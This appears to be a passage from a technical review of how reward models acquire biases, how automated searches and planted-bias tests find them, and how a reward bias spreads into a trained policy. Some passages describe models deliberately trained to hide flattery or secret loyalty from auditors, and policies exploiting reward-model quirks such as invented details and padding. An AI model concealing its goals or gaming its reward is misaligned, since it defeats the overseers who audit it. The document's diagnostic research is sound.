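The search selects candidates from the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates for which no other candidate has both a higher reward, R(A), and a lower judge preference, J(A). Suppose three candidates have R(A) of 2, 1 and 0.5, and J(A) of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. The third is off the frontier because the second has a higher reward and a lower judge preference. The first and second are on it because the first has the highest reward and the second has the lowest judge preference. If the frontier has too few candidates, the search keeps them all, adds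 the frontier of the remaining candidates, and repeats until it has enough.

To pass validation, a candidate needs a positive R(A) and a J(A) below 0.5, both statistically significant after correction for the number of candidates tested. Usually between zero and five candidates per topic passed. Wang and colleagues then removed duplicates and features they didn't consider undesirable, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

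They tested these 17 on another set of unseen prompts. An effect had to appear with at least two of the three rewriters, so they took the second-smallest of the three p-values, doubled it, corrected it for the 17 candidates, and required a result below 0.01. Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge:

| Topic | Confirmed features |
|---|---|
| Made-up events | An unsourced quotation from a named official or agency |
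| The model's consciousness | Short explanations of terms in brackets; a claim to learn continuously |
| Political opinions | An opening that promises objective analysis; triple spaces between words |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism; a suggestion to see a mental health professional; encouragement to gather evidence |
| Unethical behaviour | A checklist for reporting the behaviour; a description of mistakes that get people caught |

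The other seven failed for different reasons. Ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward model's score, but the judge did not clearly disfavor it. In responses suggesting TikTok ideas, the judge disfavored long, multi-sentence bullets, but the reward model did not clearly favor them.

### How the search reached triple spaces

One of the sampled answers about politics contained a typo. The language model proposed typos as a feature, and the search moved from typos to spacing in later rounds.

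| Generation | Feature | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 2 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 4 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model penalised the first two features, so a search that kept only features with a positive R(A) would have dropped them immediately. They stayed on the frontier because the judge almost never preferred the edited version. With a J(A) of 0.00, doubled words could leave the frontier only if another candidate also scored 0.00 and had a higher reward.

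None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so a comparison of natural responses could not have found this preference. The estimates in the table come from small batches, and the drop from 0.91 to 0.41 may be noise. Wang and colleagues later tested triple spaces on all 20 topics and found the preference on most, but not all, of the conversational topics that call for plain text. They don't know its cause. Human preference data probably contain very little text with triple spaces, which would leave the reward model's response to it largely to chance.

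### Invented quotations and bare refusals

The unsourced quotation led to a more worrying result. In one pair, a user asked whether a newspaper had printed a correction to a poll. The original answer declined to give information about specific articles. The rewriter added that the newspaper's editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe", had said, "That's false."

Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference for invented facts, so they wrote their own feature description asking for specific, subtly false details about the fictitious event. Adding such details raised the reward model's score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the version with them in only 15.6% of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2.52-point lead implies that the version with the details would be preferred 93% of the time. The increase is also slightly larger than the 2.30 points the same reward model gave for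 lists in how-to guides, where lists are often useful.

Some of the other confirmed features are harder to interpret because many of the sampled answers were bare refusals. Asked to confirm that aircraft trails are part of a plot, one model wrote only "I can't help with that." The rewriter added a sentence recommending a mental health professional in case of distress, which lengthened the answer from 5 words to 18. It had been instructed to keep the length about the same, but that was impossible here. The reward model may simply score a refusal higher when any other sentence is added to it. Adding an unrelated, harmless sentence to the same refusals would test this.

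### Is it worth searching in rounds?

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of testing 320 candidates per topic: five rounds with four variations of each survivor, three rounds with eight variations, and a flat search that tests all 320 at once. The five-round search found the strongest and most varied biases, and the flat search did worst. They treat this result as preliminary because they ran each search only once and only six topics produced features that passed validation.

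Even if the advantage is real, the variations may not account for all of it. The longer searches retest the surviving features on new prompts in each round, which weeds out those that did well by luck, while the flat search picks its ten finalists after a single batch of 32 prompts. The triple-space feature is more direct evidence that variations help, since no sampled answer had it. The researchers' experiment with planted biases also suggests that the first proposals tend to miss features that are rare in the sampled answers.

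### Searching the preference data

A reward model learns from human choices, so one can also search those choices for patterns. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for seven preference datasets. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair of responses. They then used a sparse autoencoder to express each difference in terms of 32 features, with about four active in a typical pair.

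The features were only numbers at that stage, so for each feature, a language model read five pairs in which the feature was strong and wrote a short description. Another model used the description to label 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues kept the description only if the labels matched the feature's values better than chance. They then used regression to find which features predicted the human choices, controlling for length.

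On average, the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over random guessing. Some were familiar, such as a preference for Markdown formatting among users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Others were features that few people would think to test for. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, and the responses that users chose over refusals were often toxic.

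These features describe patterns in human choices, and a reward model trained on those choices may not learn every pattern. The method also depends on what the embeddings represent. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. An embedding that captures meaning would probably also miss triple spaces.

### Scoring every one-word answer

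Some of a reward model's preferences don't come from its preference data. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 answers for reward models built on the language model Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Two of the reward models had the same developer and preference data but different base models. The one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

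*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) tested this difference with 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups, individual achievement and relationships. Reward models built on Llama ranked achievement words, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma group ranked relationship words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the *worst* thing. The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models gave to these words before any reward training, so a search of the preference data could not have revealed it.

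The one-token search is exhaustive, so nobody has to propose the right candidate first. It also found that reward models gave low scores to words for some groups, including "Jews" and "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest this may be a side effect of training for harmlessness. If labellers often rejected hateful responses that mentioned these groups, the reward model could have learned to penalise the words themselves.

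But one word can't contain a list, a hedge or an invented quotation. Even testing every two-token answer would require about 16 billion scores per prompt with Llama's vocabulary. For longer answers, the researchers used an optimization method that searches for high- and low-scoring sequences without testing every possible one.

### Learning to explain individual preferences

He and colleagues start with pairs of responses that the reward model has already ranked. A language model suggests features that might explain each ranking, and the researchers check its suggestions with the adding and removing tests described earlier. They also use the test results to train the language model. It first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o, and further training then favours its successful suggestions over its failed ones. For the reward model FsfairX, this last step raised the share of suggestions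 that passed in both directions from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o's own suggestions.

To look for biases, they collected explanations for 50 pairs ranked by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They grouped the features that passed and arrived at six suspected biases:

- padding
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's details back to them
- mentioning uses beyond the question
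- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

A language model filtered the features by whether they appeared unrelated to quality. Unlike Wang and colleagues, the researchers did not require a judge to prefer the version without the feature.

An explanation that works for one pair may not describe a general preference. Padding is on this list, but a larger summary of the same reward model's preferences also includes plain, direct answers with little unnecessary commentary. The reward model can favor padding in some pairs and directness in others. Measuring the edit effect of each feature on a broad sample of responses would show which matters more.

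He and colleagues also retrained the reward model on pairs in which the worse response had one of the six features. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test with responses that exploit reward models' weaknesses, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of this gain didn't depend on finding the biases. The discovered biases made more difference on JudgeBiasBench, where accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, but only to 70.1% with ordinary data.

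### Features written as code

People can disagree about which responses fit a description like "polished language". Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, avoid this by having a language model write each suspected shortcut as short code that returns true or false for any text. They run the code on the whole dataset, test whether the result predicts the label, and repeat the test on held-out data. A language model then edits examples to remove the shortcut without changing the correct label, and the code checks that the shortcut is gone. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label falls, the classifier was relying on the shortcut.

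On MultiNLI, the search found ten shortcuts, including the word overlap and negation described in earlier research. BERT relied on nine of them, and a newer model, RoBERTa, relied on six. One shortcut was a pattern with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It multiplied the odds of the associated label by about ten, but removing it had no clear effect on either model.

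Ravuru and Srivastava carried out only the first half of the procedure on preference data, searching the examples in RewardBench 2 without testing a reward model. Among the safety questions, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly. This may be appropriate, since refusing is the correct response to many harmful requests. Among the factual questions, Markdown headings predicted the label, which is more suspicious because a reward model could score well by using the layout.

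Code can easily and precisely detect features such as triple spaces, lists and long answers, but many others, such as flattery and invented facts, are hard to express in code and can't be detected reliably. None of 95 candidates passed on the questions that test precise instruction-following, but the researchers point out that the data may still contain patterns their code couldn't express.

### Generating failures without naming them

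Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, generate responses that the reward model scores wrongly, without describing a bias. To find good responses with low scores, they start with a language model trained to write the kind of response people prefer. At each step, they take the language model's most probable next tokens and pick one that gives the unfinished response a low reward, while trying to keep the text fluent. To find bad responses with high scores, they use a language model trained on reversed preferences and pick tokens that give high rewards instead. A good response counts as a failure if the reward model scores it below the original bad response.

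Steering a response towards a low score could also make it worse, in which case the low score would be correct. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check whether the responses were still good. Their method found failures more often than random changes or edits to a fixed list of features did among good responses, but not among bad ones. Retraining reward models with corrected failures improved their robustness to perturbations such as padding and misspellings by 35% to 45% on average.

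This may be enough for a developer who only wants a better reward model. Anyone who wants to know what was wrong with the model would still have to work out what its failures have in common. A language model could propose features from those failures, as it does from sampled answers in Wang and colleagues' search.

### Biases that the judge shares

The condition J(A) < 0.5 removes any feature that the judge prefers. If the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers flattery as much as the AI judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study did, the search will discard flattery, however strongly the reward model favours it.

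Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little, because readers can see for themselves that the biases on the list are undesirable. This is a reasonable defence of the features on the list, but it doesn't apply to those the judge removed. Their manual check can't recover those features either, since it can only shorten the list. People could instead review the features with the highest R(A) regardless of the judge's verdict. The search could also be repeated with a different judge, or with a second reward model in the judge's place, which would reveal features that the two reward models score differently.

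Some biases are missing from the 17 candidates for other reasons. Fein and colleagues found that several reward models, including Skywork-V2-8B, favour confident wrong answers over hedged ones, but no candidate describes a preference for confidence. Length is also missing, but the search was unlikely to find it because the researchers discouraged proposals that require major changes and told the rewriters to preserve length. The lack of candidates for 13 topics is therefore weak evidence that the reward model has no biases there.

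### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

A feature can pass every test even though its description names only a special case of what the reward model prefers. The search found a preference for quotations from officials, but the researchers' own test showed that invented details in general raised the score. "Triple spaces" could likewise be one example of a preference for unusual spacing. An investigator could find the limits of that preference by testing whether double spaces, tabs and blank lines also raise the score.

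A description can also be too broad, as with bracketed explanations of technical terms. In the printed examples, the rewriter inserted these into short answers about whether an AI has experiences. One answer describes the model as "a computer program (software algorithm)". The experiment shows that Skywork-V2-8B favours pointless explanations of this kind, but it isn't evidence that the reward model is wrong to favour helpful ones, such as those that often help in medical answers.

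Wang and colleagues checked that a language model could usually guess the intended feature from an original answer and its rewrite. This confirms that the rewriter followed the feature's description, but it can't show whether the description is right, because every rewrite was based on it.

A known bias can also look like a discovery when it is given a new name. *BiasScope* (2026), an automated search for biases in AI judges, reports an "elaboration bias" in Qwen3-8B, a preference for detail that adds nothing to relevance or accuracy. This bias is very close to the familiar preference for longer responses.

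### False positives

With 320 candidates per topic, about 16 could pass a single test at the 5% level by chance. The search also picks the candidates with the most extreme results, so their measured effects will tend to be too large even when real.

Testing the finalists on new prompts addresses both problems. The new measurements don't depend on the luck that got a candidate selected, so the correction only has to cover the finalists. With ten finalists, each needs a p-value below 0.005. If Wang and colleagues had relied on the original prompts, they would have had to correct for all 320 candidates and require a p-value below about 0.00016.

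Their Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive. Ravuru and Srivastava first use a more lenient method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the features that pass. This suits an early stage of a search because later tests can remove false positives but won't examine biases that were missed.

Seven of Wang and colleagues' 17 candidate biases failed the final test. Some may have been false positives, but the test had a stricter threshold than validation and required the effect to appear with at least two rewriters, so others may be real but weak.

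These corrections only protect against chance findings. If adding almost any sentence to a bare refusal raises its score, a suggestion to see a professional, a checklist for reporting the behaviour and a list of common mistakes could all pass on new prompts with all three rewriters. The search would then report this one bias as three.

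## Testing the diagnostics against planted biases

Wang and colleagues confirmed ten biases in Skywork-V2-8B, but they can't say how many their search missed, because nobody has a complete list of the model's biases. Measuring what a diagnostic misses requires a known bias, so researchers usually plant one. They give a reward model a particular preference, then check whether the diagnostic finds it.

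A diagnostic's recall is the share of real biases that it reports. Its false positive rate is the share of unbiased features that it reports as biases. Both matter, since a diagnostic that reported every feature would have perfect recall. Suppose a reward model has 20 biases among 320 features. A diagnostic that reports 15 of the biases and 6 of the 300 other features has a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 2%, but 6 of its 21 reports are wrong.

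Investigators can get known answers for testing a diagnostic by adding a bonus to the score of every response with a feature, by training a reward model on data in which the feature accompanies the preferred response, or by having people write the counterfactual versions of a text. With a bonus, the investigator knows the exact size of the bias. Training produces a more realistic preference, but the investigator knows only what the data contained, not how much of it the model learned. Human-written counterfactuals plant no bias, but they give a careful measurement of an existing model's preferences, and investigators can check cheaper methods against it.

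### Adding a bonus to the score

Let A(y) be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 otherwise. The altered reward model is

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) + b·A(y).

An investigator can run a diagnostic on both R and R′. The edit effect should be exactly b larger on R′ than on R, whatever R's original preference for the feature. This comparison checks whether the edits work, because the measured increase will be only 0.9b if the rewriter fails to add the feature in 10% of cases.

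Adding a bonus b only to responses with a feature, such as a list, is a poor check for confounding because the naive difference in average scores also rises by exactly b. An estimator that attributes to lists the effects of whatever tends to accompany them would pass. To expose this error, the test data must contain a confound, such as the typos that Reber and colleagues put into reviews beginning with a vowel.

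An investigator could also ensure that a particular bias is absent. If a program strips all bold formatting from a response before the reward model scores it, the true effect of bold text is exactly zero. Any effect that a diagnostic still measures must come from chance, off-target changes or confounding, so a report of a bias towards bold text would be a false positive.

### The recall of an automated search

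Wang and colleagues planted biases to test the first step of their search, in which a language model reads scored responses and proposes features. They chose three features that a regular expression (a simple text-matching rule) can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", Markdown section headers, and lists. They used one reward model to produce both the reward score and the judge's score. When a response had the feature, they added a bonus of b to the reward score and subtracted b from the judge's score. They also added random noise to both scores to represent the effects of features they didn't know about.

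Wang and colleagues first kept the bonus for affirmative openings fixed and varied the noise. The language model still proposed relevant features when the noise was much larger than the bonus. This result may overstate its recall, because they suggest that the model doesn't strictly propose features that separate high scores from low ones. It may simply mention whatever stands out in the responses. A run with the bonus set to zero would show how often it proposes affirmative openings when they earn no bonus.

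They then compared combinations of features and topics that differed in the share of sampled responses with the feature. Recall was highest when the feature was neither rare nor nearly universal. This makes sense, because if a share p of responses have the feature, the bonus adds b²p(1 − p) to the variance of the scores, which is largest when p is one half. A rare feature may also be missing from the few responses that the language model reads. If 5% of responses have the feature and the model reads four, the chance that at least one of them has it is 19%.

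The exact shape of this relationship is uncertain. Each condition had ten runs, so 8 successes would be compatible with a true recall from 49% to 94%, and 5 successes with 24% to 76%. The researchers also varied the share by choosing different features and topics, so some of the differences in recall may come from how noticeable a feature is on a given topic.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive biases. The experiment supports this for the proposal step, but a bias also has to pass selection and validation. If each of the three stages kept a real bias 80% of the time, overall recall would be about 51%.

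The result is less reassuring about rare features, which seem to matter more. Of the ten biases the search confirmed in Skywork-V2-8B, seven appeared in 6% or fewer of the sampled responses. The search can find such features by varying its first proposals, as it did with triple spaces, but the recall experiment didn't test that step.

### Training on a planted correlation

In 2024, before anyone had planted biases to test an automated search, Zhang and colleagues showed that a small amount of data can bias a reward model. They removed every example containing the format being studied from a preference dataset, then added pairs in which the preferred response had bold text or a list and the rejected response was the same text without it. They trained a reward model on each mixture and measured how often it preferred the formatted version in 200 edited pairs.

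| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the formatted examples were removed, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. The measured preference grows with the dose, as it should if edited pairs detect the bias that training planted. But the test is not very sensitive. With 200 pairs, chance alone can move a result by about seven points, so the reward model with the smallest dose of bold text can't be distinguished from the one with none.

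This test also favours edited pairs, because Zhang and colleagues made the training and test pairs in the same way. If removing a list tends to leave awkward sentences, the reward model could have learned to penalise those sentences instead of rewarding lists, and the test would give the same result.

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) planted a form of sycophancy in preference data whose prompts contain a question and the user's tentative answer. They added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred responses when the user was correct, and to 20% of the rejected responses when the user was wrong. For comparison, they trained another reward model on the same data without the phrase. When they varied how often the phrase accompanied a correct answer in the test data, the biased model's accuracy fell to 47% in the worst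 case, slightly below the 49% for random scores.

In a second experiment, they planted a correlation by selecting examples instead of editing them, which avoids the traces a rewriter might leave. From a collection of shoe reviews, they kept positive ones that mentioned colour and negative ones that mentioned size. A reward model trained to prefer the correct sentiment label was then right only 31% of the time in the worst case. But the reward models in both experiments were small networks that took their input from BERT, so they may not learn planted correlations the way current reward models do.

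A more natural planted bias comes from a feature that correlates with quality. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a language model to write good responses containing the word "AI" and poor responses without it. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred response contained the word in 41.21% of the resulting preference pairs, and only the rejected response did in 0.12%. This imbalance did not come from a preference for the word itself, since GPT-4.1 chose the response without "AI" 79.4% of the time when two responses had similar content.

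The reward model trained on these rankings nevertheless preferred the version with "AI" in 76.9% of 1,000 new pairs with similar content, by an average of 0.61 points. It had learned to reward the word as well as the quality that went with it. A reward model like this would be good for comparing diagnostics, because the investigator knows both the planted feature and what it was confounded with. As with any bias planted through training, though, the exact effect of the edit is unknown. A diagnostic may also find nothing because the training failed to plant the bias.

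### Blind audits

In a blind audit, the auditor doesn't know what the developer planted. The largest tests of this kind use language models rather than reward models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

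The agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model. With its best tool, which had another language model write many varied texts for the target to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%. Success rates varied widely between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. With a tool that supplied summaries of longer test conversations, it identified the deference in 41 runs and the concern for animal welfare in 37.

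The agent's success also depended on whether a model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it or from conversations demonstrating it. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained with documents, but the tool improved results only modestly on models trained with conversations. A developer who tested the tool only on models trained with documents would greatly overestimate its recall.

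These success rates are a poor guide to false positives, because one correct guess out of ten counts as a success, with no penalty for the other nine. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes open-ended audits of two language models, one with a planted preference for owls and the other for the soft drink Fanta. About 25% of sessions produced reports of a bias in favour of nuclear energy that nobody had planted. At that rate, a developer who ran ten independent sessions and acted on every reported bias would have about a 94% chance of acting on this one.

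Some of those reports might be correct, because a language model can have a tendency that nobody planted. The same is true of reward models. Zhang and colleagues' baseline preferred bold text in 57.5% of pairs, although they had removed every training example that contained it, so a diagnostic that reported a weak preference for bold text in that model might well be right. Planting a bias therefore helps to measure recall, but measuring false positives requires features known to have no effect, such as formatting that a program removes before scoring.

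### Edits written by people

In *CEBaB*, Abraham and colleagues (2022) created reference answers for testing diagnostics without planting a bias. They paid crowd workers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different, making that aspect positive, negative or unmentioned. The originals and rewrites totalled 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled every text for each aspect and gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the change the editor was asked to make.

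People rated the edited reviews too, so the dataset shows how much an aspect affects readers' ratings as well as a model's. The table gives the average change in rating when an aspect goes from negative to positive, for people and for a BERT classifier trained to predict the ratings.

| Aspect | People | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 stars | 1.90 stars |
| Service | 0.98 stars | 1.42 stars |
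| Ambiance | 0.93 stars | 1.27 stars |
| Noise | 0.72 stars | 0.75 stars |

BERT apparently gives service and ambiance more weight than people do, which would count as a bias by the human standard.

Abraham and colleagues used the human edits to test methods that estimate such effects without them. For each pair of reviews, they calculated the actual change in the classifier's output and the change that a method predicted. The method's error is the average distance between the two:

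error = (1/n) Σ Dist(N(edited) − N(original), predicted change),

where N is the classifier's output and n is the number of pairs. They used three measures of distance, which compare the direction of the changes, their size, or both.

A simple baseline was the most successful method. To estimate the effect of better food on a review, it finds a different real review with good food and the same labels for the other three aspects, then compares the classifier's outputs. Only two other methods equalled it on any measure: a regression on the labelled aspects, and a method that removes an aspect from the classifier's internal representation of the text. The naive difference in averages did worse than both the baseline and the regression. Part of the baseline's advantage is that it uses predicted labels for all four aspects, which several other methods don't.

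For reward models, this suggests comparing existing responses that match on their other measured features before paying for rewrites. But the study tested whether methods could estimate the effects of four aspects the researchers had already chosen, so it doesn't show whether a search would find an unknown bias. The reference effects are also imperfect, because editors often had to change much of a review and the labels only confirm what happened to the four aspects. If editors also tended to write more politely when they made the food sound better, the effect attributed to food would include some effect of politeness.

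### How planted biases differ from natural ones

Text-matching rules can detect nearly all the features that researchers have planted in reward models, including lists, bold text, a fixed phrase and the word "AI". Of the ten natural biases that Wang and colleagues confirmed, such rules could reliably detect only two, triple spaces and an opening that promises objective analysis. The others, such as praise for a conspiracy theorist's vigilance, depend on meaning. High recall on planted features may therefore not imply high recall on natural biases.

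Planted biases also tend to apply to all prompts, whereas Skywork-V2-8B favoured lists in how-to guides but not on varied prompts. An investigator can imitate this by adding a bonus on only one topic.

Training can make a planted bias unnaturally easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 language models, each further trained for one narrow purpose. An AI agent could identify that purpose by comparing a model's internal activity before and after this training, even on unrelated text. The paper calls the detectable biases "artificially strong" compared with those from realistic training, and recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Zhang and colleagues' biased pairs made up only a small fraction of otherwise ordinary data, which makes their reward models more realistic in this respect.

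Planting a bias can also damage a model in ways that make the bias harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested 80 published language models with a hidden decision rule and found that their conversation quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's. Planting the same rules with direct preference optimization did much less damage. In another set of 19 models, one method of reading words from a model's internal activity revealed the planted behaviour more clearly when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Mixing in ordinary conversations, which resembles the advice above, sometimes made the damage worse.

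Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend averaging the parameters of the trained model with those of the original. Giving more weight to the original preserves more of its abilities and weakens the planted behaviour. The same technique might produce a series of reward models with gradually weaker biases. Testing a diagnostic on each one would show how strong a bias must be for the diagnostic to find it.

Diagnostics can also be tested against natural biases that are already documented. Ravuru and Srivastava count it as a success that their search rediscovered the word-overlap and negation shortcuts. However, a language model that proposes word overlap was probably trained on text about it, so rediscovering a famous shortcut is much easier than finding an unknown one. They also ran the search on two datasets of film reviews, where it found no shortcut that the classifier relied on. Retraining the classifier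 to ignore the candidate shortcuts brought no improvement, which is consistent with a true negative.

### Tests that disagree about the best method

Even good tests with known answers can rank methods differently. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared tests of 22 methods for making classifiers ignore spurious features. One test, Waterbirds, uses pictures of birds in which the background usually indicates the type of bird. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on another image test, NICO++. Averaging the two results would have hidden this difference.

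Bell and colleagues set three requirements for a useful test. Ordinary training must produce a model that does worse on some groups of examples than on others, the test must give different methods different scores, and it should agree with other tests of the same kind of problem. To decide which tests are of the same kind, they measure how much a spurious feature adds to the difficulty:

K = log [P(labels | reweighted model) / P(labels | ordinary model)].

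The probabilities are for the correct labels in the group where the ordinary model does worst. The reweighted model's training gave more weight to small groups. A large K means that discouraging use of the spurious feature helps a lot. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds but −0.47 for NICO++, where the spurious feature is apparently not the main difficulty. MultiNLI, which Ravuru and Srivastava used, has a K of −0.15 and failed the third requirement because its agreement with other tests didn't depend on how close their K values were to its own.

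These tests concern methods for removing a bias from a classifier, but the requirements apply equally to diagnostics for reward models. Suppose we add a bonus of b to the reward and check whether the measured effect rises by b. This check fails the second requirement if we are choosing between the naive difference and edited pairs, because both pass it.

Bell and colleagues advise choosing a method by its results on the test most similar to one's own problem. For a developer worried about rare biases on particular topics, a better test would plant a feature that depends on meaning, appears in about 2% of responses and earns a small bonus on one topic only. The developer would learn little from planting a preference for lists on every prompt.

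## From a bias in the reward to a change in the policy

Even if a reward model favours lists, a policy trained on its scores may not write more of them. Under weak optimization pressure, the change in how often the policy uses a feature depends on the average score of the starting policy's responses with the feature minus the average score of those without it. The edit effect can differ from this gap, so it can be wrong even about the direction of the change.

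### The optimized policy

Reinforcement learning from a reward model usually tries to raise the score while keeping the policy close to where it started. Shapira and colleagues write this as a policy π that maximises, for each prompt x,

E_π[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base),

where π_base is the starting policy and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_base. A larger β weakens the penalty and so strengthens the push toward high scores. If the policy could take any form at all, the best one would be

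π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting policy's responses and makes the probabilities add up to one.

In this idealised picture, optimization only changes the probabilities of responses that the starting policy could already produce. If one response scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7 with β = 1 and about 20 with β = 3. Real training only approximates this, since a neural network can't adjust the probability of each response separately and developers often stop before training has converged.

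### Drift as a covariance

Let g(x, y) be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The feature's share under the optimized policy is E[g·e^(βr)]/Z, where E is an average over the starting policy's responses. Its original share is E[g], which equals E[g]·Z/Z. Subtracting one from the other gives

drift = (E[g·e^(βr)] − E[g]·E[e^(βr)]) / Z = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z.

This is the central theorem of Shapira and colleagues, and it holds for any β. It also works for features that come in degrees, such as length. When β is small, e^(βr) is roughly 1 + βr and Z is roughly 1, so

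drift ≈ β · Cov(g, r).

For a yes-or-no feature with a starting share of p, the right-hand side equals

β · p(1 − p) · (average score with the feature − average score without it).

The last factor is the naive difference, measured here on one policy's responses to one prompt. It includes the effects of everything that accompanies the feature. Those effects should be included when predicting drift, because optimization makes high-scoring responses more likely and so makes all their features more common, including those that did not raise the score.

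An edit effect therefore gives only part of the prediction, and the other part can be larger or have the opposite sign. The same is true of a reliance coefficient from a regression that includes other features.

### A rare feature and a correlated one

For a yes-or-no feature, the exact result is easiest to use when stated as odds. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) among responses with the feature, and m₀ the average among those without it. Optimization multiplies the feature's odds by m₁/m₀.

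Suppose a feature adds one point to the score of any response and is independent of everything else that affects the score. With β = 1, the odds that a response has the feature grow by a factor of 2.72. If 10% of responses had the feature before, its odds rise from 1 to 9 to 2.72 to 9, or about 23% of responses. If 0.1% had it, its share rises only to about 0.27%. Edited pairs would show the same one-point bias in both cases, but a user would notice only the increase to 23%.

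A rare feature can still become common if training continues. If each round of training starts from the previous round's policy, the exponents add, so three rounds with β = 1 have the same effect as one round with β = 3. The feature that starts in 0.1% of responses would appear in 2% after three rounds and 52% after seven.

Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of growth with a reward model they had trained to favour bold text and lists. The table shows how often each policy used the two formats. DPO is direct preference optimization, and PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

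| Policy | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| DPO in a single round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO in three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Three rounds of DPO raised the shares of responses with bold text and with lists by a similar number of percentage points, but multiplied the odds of bold text by 99 and those of lists by only 3.4. The reward model's preferences had looked about equally strong in edited pairs, where it chose the version with bold text 83% of the time and the version with a list 80% of the time. These rates don't measure how much higher the formatted version scored, so bold text may have raised the reward more than lists did. Bold text may also have appeared alongside other features that the reward model scored highly.

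In the second example, the edit effect is zero. Half of a policy's answers are correct, and a correct answer earns one point. A step-by-step layout appears in 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, but adding or removing it never changes the score. With β = 1, the share of correct answers rises from 50% to e/(1 + e), or about 73%. The share of answers with the layout therefore rises from 50% to 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27%, or about 64%.

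In this example, even very strong optimization pressure can't raise the layout's share above 80%, because that is its share among correct answers. If the reward favored a feature directly, that feature's share could approach 100%.

*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar case from an actual training run, in which the policy was learning to write small software tools. Early in training, code that was split into helper functions passed more tests, and the policy adopted that style. A few steps later, it was writing such elaborate helpers that the main function no longer had the required name, and the tools failed. The formula doesn't cover this failure because it assumes that the style stays as useful as it was in the starting policy's responses. The paper's explanation is plausible, but it is based on observing the run, not on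 a controlled test.

A developer could stop the layout from spreading by penalising it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps a feature at its original share, which is (1/β)·ln(m₁/m₀) when that number is positive. In the example it is 0.57 points. This penalty holds the layout at 50%, but the reward model now gives an answer a lower score for having the layout, and the share of correct answers reaches only 66% instead of 73%. Removing the edit effect and preventing drift are therefore different goals. They propose the penalty for agreement with a user's false belief, where an increase is bad in itself. It is harder to justify for a harmless feature that accompanies good answers.

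### Best-of-N sampling

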